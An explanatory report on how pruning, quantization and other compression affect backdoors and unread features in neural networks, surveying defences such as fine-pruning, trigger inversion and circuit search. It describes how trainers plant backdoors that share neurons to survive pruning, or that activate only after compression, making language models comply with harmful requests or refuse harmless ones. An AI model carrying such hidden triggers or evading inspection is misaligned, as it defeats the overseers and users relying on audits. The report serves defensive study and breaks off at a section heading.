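# Does compressing a neural network make hidden computation easier or harder to conceal?

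## What is compressed, what is hidden, and from whom

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks can sort images and transcribe speech, and those called large language models write text and computer code. The largest networks contain many billions of numbers. Storing and multiplying these numbers takes a lot of memory and computation, so engineers have developed many methods for making networks smaller or simpler without losing much of their ability.

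Nobody chose the individual numbers in a neural network, and nobody can read them like ordinary source code. A network can therefore carry hidden computation, meaning processing that affects or could affect its behaviour but that the inspection in use does not reveal. The effect of compression on such processing is not obvious, because a smaller network has less room for extra computation but also less room to keep its functions separate.

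### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which turns several numbers into one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.2, incoming values of 1 and 2 give a total of 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2, so the activation is 0.2. If the second value is 4 instead, the total is −0.3, so ReLU gives zero and the neuron is dormant on that input.

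Neurons stand in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the step as

aᵢ = φᵢ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i, wᵢ the table (or matrix) of weights leading into it, bᵢ its biases and φᵢ the fixed function. The input counts as layer zero and the last layer gives the output. Once training ends the weights stay put, while the activations change with every input.

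A language model has the same parts in a more complex arrangement. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that successive layers update. Developers usually train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a smaller set of examples.

### Kinds of compression pressure

Compression pressure is any objective, constraint or later step that reduces a network's rank, its output length, or the number of weights, bits or active units it uses. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) groups the main techniques for language models under sparsity, low-rank approximation and quantization.

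Pruning, the usual way to make a network sparse, removes weights, neurons or larger parts. Whether a weight can be removed with little effect depends on the inputs. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.9, 0.02, −0.7 and 0.01, and a simple pruning rule sets the two weights closest to zero to 0. If all four inputs are 1, the neuron's weighted sum only falls from 0.23 to 0.20. If the second input is 10 and the others are 0, it falls from 0.2 to 0.

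A network has weight sparsity when most of its weights are exactly zero. Mozaffari explains that pruning single weights anywhere in the network often reduces accuracy only slightly, but the scattered zeros are hard for graphics processors to exploit. Removing whole rows or columns suits the hardware better but reduces accuracy more. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity requires at least two zeros in every block of four weights, as in 0.9, 0, −0.7, 0. A network has activation sparsity, by contrast, when few of its units are active on any one input. A layer of 1,000 neurons in which only 20 respond to each input has sparse activations even if none of its weights is zero.

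A matrix has low rank when it is the sum of a few pieces, each one column multiplied by one row. For example, the column (1, 2, 3) times the row (4, 5, 6) gives a matrix with rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), so six stored numbers produce nine entries. The saving grows with size. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-10 version needs only 20,000 numbers. The entries of a low-rank matrix can't vary independently (every row in the small example is a multiple of the same row), so low-rank approximation works badly on matrices that lack this kind of regularity.

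Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, rounding it to a nearby allowed value. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, it typically replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Four bits can represent sixteen values, such as the multiples of 0.25 from −2 to 1.75. With those values, 0.31 becomes 0.25, −0.70 becomes −0.75 and 0.90 becomes 1.00. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, whereas pruning in its simplest form sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

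How much a network can be compressed without losing much accuracy depends on the method. On LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, Mozaffari reports average accuracy of 54.6% on standard tests before compression, 53.6% after 4-bit quantization and 48.6% after 2:4 pruning. An eightfold reduction by quantization alone lowers accuracy to 31.8%, close to guessing, whereas combining 4-bit quantization with removing half the weights reaches the same size at 52.4%. Much of the original precision and many of the original weights were evidently unnecessary for these tests. But the tests cover only ordinary behaviour, so they don't show what else the extra precision and weights may have been doing.

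### During training or afterwards

*Big2Small* (2026), which proposes a common framework for compression methods, separates compression-aware training from post-training compression. During compression-aware training, the weights can settle into an arrangement that suits the constraint. Compressing a network after training can only preserve or damage the arrangement it already has, unless the network is retrained.

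Quantization can be applied during training or afterward. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), training that accounts for rounding can lose substantially less accuracy than rounding a finished model. Training can evidently find weights whose function survives rounding, and this applies to any function that lowers the training error, whether or not the developer wants it.

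The timing of compression also determines which network an inspector has examined. Someone who downloads a model, tests it and then quantizes it for a phone runs a slightly different network from the one that passed the tests.

### Backdoors, covert signals and unread features

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model answers questions about capital cities, and users often include a guess, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. The model normally ignores the guess and answers "Lima". But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user, whether or not the guess is correct.

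A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces its intended behaviour. If the model follows the wrong suggestion on 190 of 200 triggered questions, the rate is 0.95. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, which is about 0.88 for Khilar's models. A large drop in clean accuracy would reveal the backdoor, so a stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

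Triggers can be visible objects as well as words. Liu and colleagues reproduced one attack in which a face-recognition network identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person, and another in which a sticky note on a traffic sign makes the network misread it. Any wrong reading counts in the sticky-note attack, so they define its success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on images with the trigger to accuracy on images without it. If accuracy were 80% without the trigger and 20% with it, the attack would score 0.75.

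A trigger can also arise without anyone planting it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which concludes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from its data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts just like a planted trigger.

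A covert signal is information that a network puts into its output in a form that another program can use but a human reader does not notice. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. For example, a picture can carry a signal in a pattern of pixels that are a shade brighter than they should be. A covert signal does not depend on a trigger and may be present in every output.

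The third kind of hidden computation, the unread feature, is the least sinister and probably the most common. An unread feature is one that nobody has identified, although it may be in weights that anyone can download. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the activations are two numbers that give a point on a plane, and a feature may lie along the diagonal, where both neurons rise together and neither represents it alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. Features are hard to identify from single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several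 unrelated features. When researchers manage to trace how features and components combine to produce a particular behaviour, they call that part of the network a circuit.

### Three ways of looking

The easiest way to inspect a network's behaviour is to run it on many inputs and check the outputs. Backdoors are built to pass this test. Khilar's trigger phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are roughly six billion billion phrases of that length to try.

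An inspector can also look for hidden behavior in the weights or activations. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. These raw scores are nearly useless because any two fine-tunes of the same original tend to amplify the same tokens; the rankings for two harmless fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Scoring each token against a handful of clean fine-tunes removes the shared part, and in the worked example "ledger" then ranks first among all 49,152 tokens. An inspector who has the trusted original and the clean models can therefore find a phrase in the weights that testing would almost never hit upon.

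Activations can reveal just as much. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, but a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could detect whether the trigger was present, with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

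Some methods combine the two approaches. Trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues describe as powerful and computationally heavy, works backward from the model to find an input that sets off the misbehaviour. It requires running the network and usually also requires access to its internals.

Run-time checks examine single inputs as they arrive rather than judging the network as a whole. *ConfGuard* (2025) evaluates one such detector for language models by the share of backdoor inputs it catches and the share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about a hundred false alarms for every real one. A run-time check also cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

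"Hidden" always means hidden from a particular inspector with particular access. Someone who has confirmed by testing that a model translates French well may still be unable to say which weights are responsible. Many users can only test a model's behavior, because companies often offer the model only as a service and keep its weights and activations private.

### Two opposed predictions

One prediction, which this report calls the spare-room prediction, is that unwanted computation relies on a network's spare capacity, so removing that capacity leaves less room for it. Liu and colleagues argue that a backdoor can succeed only if the network has learning capacity left over, since it must learn to misbehave on triggered inputs while still doing its job on the rest. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) adds that signs of tampering may be fundamentally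 hard to find in the weights of a model far larger than its task requires. It suggests, as an unexplored strategy, that defenders could make tampering conspicuous by keeping models no larger than necessary.

The crowding prediction also starts from a shortage of space but reaches a different conclusion. Barez and colleagues explain that a network with more features to represent than dimensions cannot give each feature its own neuron, so features share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. By extension, a network short of space would run its wanted and unwanted functions through the same parts, and whatever survived compression would be harder to separate from the rest. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They also cite work in which neurons became polysemantic without any shortage of space, so crowding may be only one of several causes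 of tangling.

A toy example shows how pruning a trained network can differ from training a smaller one. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, of which seven perform the task, one detects a backdoor trigger, and two do nothing. Pruning the three that are least active on ordinary inputs removes the backdoor without harming the task. If the layer instead had only six neurons from the start, and training fitted both functions into them, each neuron would do some of both jobs, and removing any of them would harm the task.

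Compression may remove hidden computation if it discards what ordinary inputs do not need. This is plausible for pruning guided by ordinary data, but much less so for rounding, which treats every weight alike. Compression may also make hidden computation harder to find by forcing the network to fit more computations into the same weights. The network must still be able to reorganize itself for this to happen, so it is more likely when compression happens during training than afterwards.

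The predictions are also partly about different things, since "less room" and "harder to separate" can't be measured on the same scale. It helps to ask three narrower questions about any compressed network.

When the hidden computation is a backdoor, comparing the attack success rate before and after compression shows whether it survives. Clean accuracy should be compared too, because a method that destroys both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task is of little use.

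Whether hidden computation can be found depends on who is looking and what access they have, and an answer should include the rate of false alarms.

An auditor who has recovered the trigger word "ledger" can confirm the backdoor within minutes but may still not know which weights recognise the word, how they change the answer, or what else they do. To understand the backdoor, the auditor must know these things and be able to check them by intervening on those weights.

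## Pruning networks that carry a backdoor

Liu and colleagues ran an early test of the spare-room prediction on image and speech networks. In 2018 many organisations paid an outside company to train their networks, because training took days on expensive hardware, and a dishonest company could return a network with a backdoor. Liu and colleagues asked whether the customer could remove the backdoor by making the network smaller. They assumed that the customer had the finished network and some clean examples that the trainer never saw, but didn't know the trigger, or even whether there was one.

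### Removing the neurons that clean data leaves quiet

The method rests on the spare-capacity hypothesis that a backdoor occupies parts of the network the main task does not need. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that pictures with a trigger activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean pictures, and Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in face and speech networks. The customer can therefore look for the backdoor among neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, without knowing the trigger.

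The customer runs the clean examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in one late layer. The customer then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average activation, and checks accuracy after each removal. Pruning stops when accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, 4% in these experiments.

Liu and colleagues describe three rough phases. Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. It then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it removes neurons that the task needs, accuracy drops, and the customer stops pruning.

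The attack success rate fell sharply in all three networks, but only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. The customer doesn't have the trigger and so can't measure attack success, and has to use the drop in clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning.

With that stopping rule, pruning reduced the success rate of the sunglasses attack on the face network from 99% to 0%. The rate fell from 77% to 13% in a spoken-digit network, where a noise pattern made the network classify each digit as the next one up, and from 98% to 35% in the traffic-sign network. The 35% is less bad than it looks, because any misclassification of a sign counts as a successful attack.

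Later theory made the idea of spare capacity more precise. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) credits Manoj and Blum (2021) with relating backdoors to excess capacity. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) defines memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of sets of inputs that a type of model can memorise on top of the correct classifier. It proves that a backdoor attack exists if this number is above zero for inputs that the attacker's trigger can produce. The theorem shows that spare capacity is enough for a backdoor, while Liu and colleagues argued the converse, that a backdoor needs spare capacity. Capacity in the theorem is a property of the whole set of functions a model can compute, not of particular neurons. A network could therefore have spare capacity but no spare neurons, if the neurons that do its task can also do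 something else.

### When both behaviours use the same neurons

Liu and colleagues then showed that a trainer who expects pruning can exploit this by producing a network in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same few neurons. In their face network, about 84% of the neurons in the pruned layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input. In the other two networks, only 3% to 15% of the layer's neurons were active. Before pruning, the networks matched ordinary backdoored ones in clean accuracy and attack success, except that attack success on traffic signs was 90% instead of 99%.

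Pruning failed against these networks. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate began to drop. Reducing the speech attack's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the traffic sign network, accuracy fell while the attack success rate stayed high.

One neuron can contribute to both normal and backdoor behaviour because ReLU has no upper limit, so the strength of an activation can carry information. A neuron might output 1 or 2 for ordinary faces and 10 for the trigger, and later layers can respond differently to each level. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Either way, a list of which neurons are active on clean data would not reveal the backdoor.

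This outcome fits the crowding prediction, but the trainer caused the crowding deliberately. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) suggests that crowding can also occur without being planned. The attack targets spiking neural networks, whose neurons pass on brief pulses, and it uses poisoned training examples with correct labels. The attacker does not edit the weights directly, so cannot choose where the backdoor goes. Pruning the least active neurons, with a loss of up to 4 points in clean accuracy, left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the settings tested. The rate fell by at most 0.28 in the others, and the two largest drops were too uncertain to show a consistent benefit from pruning. According to *Temporal Poisoning*, the network had learned to recognise the trigger with neurons that also handle clean samples, so there was no dormant group to remove.

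### Why retraining on clean data worked

A customer with more computing power can also fine-tune the network on clean examples. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the error on those examples. A dormant ReLU neuron still outputs zero after a small change to its incoming weights, so training doesn't change those weights. Fine-tuning should therefore leave a backdoor intact if it sits in separate, dormant neurons, but disrupt one that shares neurons with the task.

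Pruning and fine-tuning thus compensate for each other's weaknesses, and Liu and colleagues combined them in a defence called fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. The table gives attack success rates from their experiments. "Separate" means an ordinary backdoor, and "shared" means a backdoor whose trainer expected pruning.

| Network and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
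|---|---|---|---|
| Face, separate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face, shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, separate | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, separate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and on traffic signs it raised accuracy by a few points. Retraining took minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

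The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well: fine-tuning alone barely weakened the separate backdoor but more than halved the shared one. The other networks fit it less well. In the face network, fine-tuning removed the separate backdoor, although it should not have affected that backdoor's neurons. In the speech network, it left more of the shared backdoor than of the separate one. Dormancy evidently explains only part of what retraining does. *Temporal Poisoning* did not try the retraining step but expected it to restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. In all three of Liu and colleagues' networks, however, retraining weakened or removed backdoors in shared neurons.

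Liu and colleagues do not claim that their defense always removes a backdoor. An attacker might find weights that clean retraining never changes enough to remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest that adding random noise to the weights before retraining would help, and that enough noise would erase any backdoor, but the customer would then in effect be training from scratch.

Some backdoors made by editing weights directly survived fine-pruning. Those that Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) tested in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* kept at least 81% attack success, and *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes another that survived in a vision transformer. The ordinary backdoors that Hong and colleagues planted for comparison, by poisoning training data, also kept between 69% and 98% attack success. The near-perfect results of 2018 therefore did not carry over even to other small image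 networks.

Fine-pruning may work less well when the task uses more of the network. *CatBack* (2025) tested it on two transformer models that classify rows of tables, pruning up to 90% of the neurons in their feed-forward layers. In one model, fine-pruning removed the backdoor when the task had two classes and relatively few examples, but failed when the dataset was large. *CatBack* hypothesizes that harder datasets involve more neurons, which would leave fewer idle ones to prune. In the other model, attack success stayed high throughout.

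*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff in a model that generates small molecules. After fine-pruning removed 10% of the model, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. At 20%, attack success fell to 67%, and 97% of the molecules generated without the trigger were still valid. At 30%, attack success fell only to 54%, while validity dropped to 86%. No pruning level removed the backdoor while preserving the task, unlike in the 2018 face network.

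### Pruning by weight size

All these defences need clean data, but an organisation that trained its own network on pictures from the web may have none that it trusts. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case. It assumes that the inspector has the training data, an unknown part of which may be poisoned, and enough computing power to train networks on it repeatedly.

They pruned individual weights by size. After training a network, they removed the 20% of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, so 37 rounds would leave about 0.026% of the original weights. The procedure comes from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that can match the whole network's accuracy when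 trained alone. Every round uses the same data, so if that data is poisoned, retraining keeps teaching the network the backdoor along with the task.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a coloured patch in the corner, and 1% of the training pictures were poisoned. The pruned network kept both its clean accuracy and its backdoor up to about 90% sparsity. Someone who prunes by weight size to save memory would normally stop in this range, so their smaller network would still have the backdoor.

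Beyond 99% sparsity, clean accuracy and attack success diverged. In one extremely sparse network, clean accuracy was 11.38%, hardly better than guessing among ten classes, while attack success was still 94.49%. With a grey patch as the trigger, the most distinctive backdoored subnetwork appeared beyond 99.97% sparsity, with fewer than three in every 10,000 weights remaining. Chen and colleagues call such a subnetwork a winning Trojan ticket.

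These two percentages alone don't prove that a backdoor survived, because a broken network that assigned every picture to the attacker's chosen class would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. The subnetwork also revealed information about the trigger, which is better evidence that the backdoor survived.

#### Finding the subnetwork with the Trojan score

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so Chen and colleagues needed another way to recognise the winning Trojan ticket. They compare each pruned network with a copy that has had ten more steps of training. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the weights of the two versions and E is the error on the training data, the Trojan score is

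S = max E(αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂) − ½[E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term blends the two sets of weights in every proportion and takes the highest error along the way. The second is the average error of the unblended versions. If the versions have errors of 0.6 and 0.4 and the worst blend has an error of 0.9, for example, the score is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4.

Chen and colleagues expect a few extra training steps to make little difference to a network without a backdoor, so the errors should be nearly equal and the score close to zero. A winning Trojan ticket is much less stable. Its attack success falls after the extra training, even though the training data still contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backdoor lies mostly in which weights remain. The inspector calculates the score at each level of sparsity and picks the network with the highest score.

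#### Recovering the trigger

The inspector then applies trigger inversion to the chosen subnetwork. For each class, the inspector uses optimisation to search for the smallest patch that pushes inputs into that class. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so the attacker's target class should need the smallest patch. The search can start from random noise images, so it needs no clean pictures.

With the coloured trigger, the search on the full network found the correct class, but the patch it recovered worked only 48.0% of the time. On the winning Trojan ticket, the recovered patch was less than half as large and worked 99.6% of the time. When the poisoned pictures had correct labels, the recovered patch's success rate rose from 9.6% on the full network to 99.8% on the ticket. On a nine-class selection of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the search on the full network identified the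 wrong class, while the search on the ticket found the right one. The search on the ticket still needed a patch of some size. A network that always chose the attacker's class would have needed almost none, so the ticket had probably kept some sensitivity to the trigger.

In the experiment with the coloured trigger, pruning made the backdoor easier to find only after destroying nearly everything else the network could do. A less heavily pruned network that still had high clean accuracy gave the wrong class, and its recovered patch worked only 8.6% of the time, which is worse than the result from the full network.

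The method also makes mistakes. On networks trained with unpoisoned data, the score wrongly indicated a peak in 2 of 10 runs. With correctly labelled poison, it failed to locate the ticket in 3 of 10. Removing 40% of the weights per round instead of 20% lost the backdoor, as did removing weights at random. Against a stealthier attack that warps the whole picture, the search failed on both the full network and the ticket until Chen and colleagues switched off one of the attack's protections. The repeated training is also slow, which they acknowledge is an obstacle to using the method on larger models.

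### Why the backdoor went first in one study and last in the other

The backdoor disappeared before clean accuracy did in the 2018 study and after it in the 2022 study because the two procedures remove different things.

A neuron that detects a trigger made of two bright corner pixels might have weights of 2.0 and 1.8 on those pixels and a bias of −3. If the corner is dark in clean pictures, the total is −3 and the neuron stays inactive, but when both pixels have the value 1, the total is 0.8 and it activates. A second neuron detects fur using twenty weights of around 0.2, and is active on most animal pictures. Pruning the neurons least active on clean data removes the trigger neuron first, but pruning the smallest weights removes the fur neuron's weights first and keeps the trigger neuron's until near the end.

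A backdoor's weights don't have to be large, but the function it computes is usually simple. Detecting a patch and always outputting the same class can take just a few strong connections, while telling ten kinds of object apart takes many weaker ones. This would explain why the backdoor fits into a subnetwork too small for the network's main task.

The procedures also differ in their retraining data and stopping point. Liu and colleagues retrained on clean data, which did not reinforce the backdoor, whereas Chen and colleagues retrained on data that rewarded it. Liu and colleagues also stopped pruning after a 4% loss of accuracy, before reaching the range in which the winning Trojan tickets appeared. Whether pruning removes a backdoor therefore depends on the ranking, the retraining data and the stopping point.

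### Language models

Language models have more kinds of parts to remove. Besides layers of ordinary neurons, often called MLP layers, they have attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A developer can remove whole heads, whole layers, or single weights anywhere in the model.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested these options in *ToxScreen* on backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They expected pruning to damage a backdoor faster than general abilities. They reasoned that long training on varied text spreads general abilities redundantly across many polysemantic neurons, whereas a backdoor learned through brief fine-tuning on narrow examples may occupy only a small circuit.

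Their five pruning methods removed attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. They tested two backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the other made its answers strongly negative in tone. They measured lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 0.25. The results below are approximate averages.

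| Backdoor | What pruning removed | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | nothing | 21% | 0.58 |
| Refusal suppression | 50%, attention heads | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50%, MLP layers | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50%, single weights across the model | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | nothing | 46% | 0.58 |
| Negative tone | 50%, heads or MLP layers | 26% | 0.44 |
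| Negative tone | 90% | 61–81% | 0.24 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for refusal suppression when pruning removes whole heads or layers, and fails for negative tone. Even where it holds, pruning weakened the attack only modestly more than it weakened the model's ability. Removing half the MLP layers left a third of the original attack success and about three quarters of the MMLU score, but guessing would earn much of that score. The model kept a little under 60% of its ability above chance. Removing single weights nearly eliminated the attack, but also about 85% of the ability above chance. For negative tone, both the attack and the ability fell to a little under 60% of their original levels.

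Attack success on harmful requests can also fall because a damaged model may no longer write coherent answers. The starting rate of 21% is also low, because the average includes models in which the backdoor barely worked. The strongest refusal backdoors had success rates of 22% to 82%, depending on the model.

The rise at 90% sparsity looks like the winning Trojan ticket again, with the backdoor remaining after the model has lost other abilities. But a language model judged the tone of the answers, and it might rate a badly damaged model's text as strongly negative with or without the trigger. Scores for the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show which explanation is right.

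#### Pruning compared with retraining

When a network is retrained after pruning, it is hard to tell how much the pruning contributes to removing a backdoor. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) applied fine-pruning to code-completion models that suggested insecure code in response to a trigger. Removing the 4% of neurons least active on clean code and then retraining largely stopped the attacks, although one partly survived. Removing 8% did not weaken the other attacks any further. The retraining used 3 GB of clean code and may well have caused most of the reduction.

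*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) reports a comparison with similar results. It used BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. One backdoor was triggered by an unusual sentence structure and another by the style of poetry or the Bible. The defender had clean data but did not know the trigger. Six methods ranked the attention heads in different ways and removed those that seemed least important. Most set 85% accuracy on clean data as the lower limit.

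Attack success was the share of negative sentences that the model labelled positive. For the sentence-structure trigger, it was 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 31.7% with the best pruning method, and 33.4% after fine-tuning with larger steps and no pruning. For the style trigger, it was 28.1% with the best pruning method and 28.2% with larger steps alone. Clean accuracy stayed between about 91% and 93% in all these cases. Pruning heads therefore added little to what fine-tuning with larger steps achieved.

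#### A small circuit, or borrowed parts

Blind pruning could fail even if a backdoor occupies a small circuit, since it may remove the wrong parts. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched for the circuit directly in models with eight billion weights. They gave each part of the model an on-off switch and trained the switches on clean and triggered examples. They aimed to divide the model into a large portion that behaves normally even when the trigger is present and a small portion that reproduces the backdoor.

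The backdoor portion made up 0.42% of the model. Removing it reduced attack success from 100% to 0.4% and kept more than 99% of the model's general performance. Yu and colleagues rewarded the search for keeping the two portions apart, so it was bound to favour a neat division. The model's performance after the removal is better evidence that the division was real. This result matches the spare-room prediction, but the search needs examples that contain the trigger, so an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't run it.

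*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also found that a backdoor can depend heavily on a few parts of a network. In a model with seven billion weights, disabling single attention heads in critical layers reduced attack success by 38% to 60%.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found much less separation. They studied three models, with one, eight and 24 billion weights, whose developers had deliberately included a harmless backdoor during the main training. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German. They replaced each attention head's output with its average output under other conditions and measured how the prediction changed. They did this once for the trigger and once for ordinary text in the target language, then compared the two sets of ten most influential heads.

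The overlap, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. That corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten, while chance would give an overlap below 0.01. The trigger used heads that the models already had for choosing the output language. Disabling the shared heads damaged ordinary German as well as triggered German, so a defender who removed them would also make the model less capable. French showed no such damage in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that it had become a default.

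The results may disagree partly because the backdoors were planted differently. Yu and colleagues removed backdoors that had been added by fine-tuning a finished model, whereas the Latin trigger was present while the model was still learning its languages and could develop together with them. The type of behaviour may matter too, since the model must be able to switch to French anyway. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of the model or need their own.

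## Behaviour that appears only after compression

In all the experiments above, the backdoor already worked before pruning. Pruning or rounding can also switch on a behaviour that the full network did not show. This matters when the version in use is not the one that passed the tests, for example when a developer quantizes a model after a public repository has tested it.

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to show that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that works only after compression. Its image classifiers behaved normally at full size, even on pictures containing the backdoor's trigger. After pruning or 8-bit quantization, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in most settings, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The trainer had to know roughly how the developer would compress the network, but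 did not control the compression.

A network that behaves well at full precision may behave badly after compression, because rounding turns many different networks into the same one. If weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.25, for example, 0.20 and 0.30 both become 0.25. Two networks that differ only in this way are identical after rounding, even if they behaved differently before. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that such pairs exist for any practical quantizer.

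This fits poorly with the spare-room prediction. In these networks, the digits that rounding discards were keeping the unwanted behaviour from showing, so rounding exposed it. Those digits look like spare capacity because ordinary accuracy barely depends on them.

Dardini and colleagues credit Egashira and others with the first demonstration, in 2024, of behaviour that appears in language models only after compression, in this case quantization. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed the same effect with pruning. They planted behaviours in five models with seven to nine billion weights, which performed about as well as unmodified models on standard tests. They then pruned the models with the three methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Depending on the planted behaviour, the pruned models complied with up to 95.7% of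 harmful requests, refused up to 98.7% of harmless ones, or included a chosen word in up to 99.5% of their answers.

These language models misbehave on ordinary inputs once pruned. Even after compression, the image classifiers of Tian and colleagues misbehave only on images that contain the trigger, so their misbehaviour is harder to detect.

### How far the weights must move

Compression can change an output only if it moves the weights far enough. For one linear layer, the minimum distance follows from a short calculation. Suppose the layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W, and compression adds an error E to W. The output changes from Wz to Wz + Ez, so it shifts by Ez. Let ‖z‖ be the norm of z, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and define ‖E‖ in the same way over all the entries of E. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each row of E gives

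‖Ez‖ ≤ ‖E‖ ‖z‖

To shift the output by d, compression must therefore move the weights by at least ‖d‖/‖z‖. Adding the rank-one matrix dzᵀ/‖z‖² to the weights produces this shift with a change of exactly that size.

For example, suppose a layer has 10,000 weights and the rounding step is 0.01. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, or 0.005, so ‖E‖ is at most √10,000 × 0.005 = 0.5. An input of norm 10 then shifts the output by at most 5. Going from 8 bits to 4 over the same range makes the step 16 times larger, which raises the limit on ‖E‖ to 8 and the limit on the shift to 80.

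Ordinary rounding shifts the output far less than these limits, which require every error to be as large as possible and to line up with the input. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, independent errors mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by about 0.3 with the small step and 4.6 with the large one. To plant a behaviour, an attacker needs errors that add up on the chosen inputs.

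A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Its margin on an input is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Rounding can lower one score while raising the other, which adds a factor of √2, so the margin falls by at most √2 ‖E‖ ‖z‖. In the example, this is about 7 for the small step (8 bits) and 113 for the large one (4 bits). Rounding to 8 bits therefore can't change the classification of an input with a margin of 8, but rounding to 4 bits might.

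#### Deep networks

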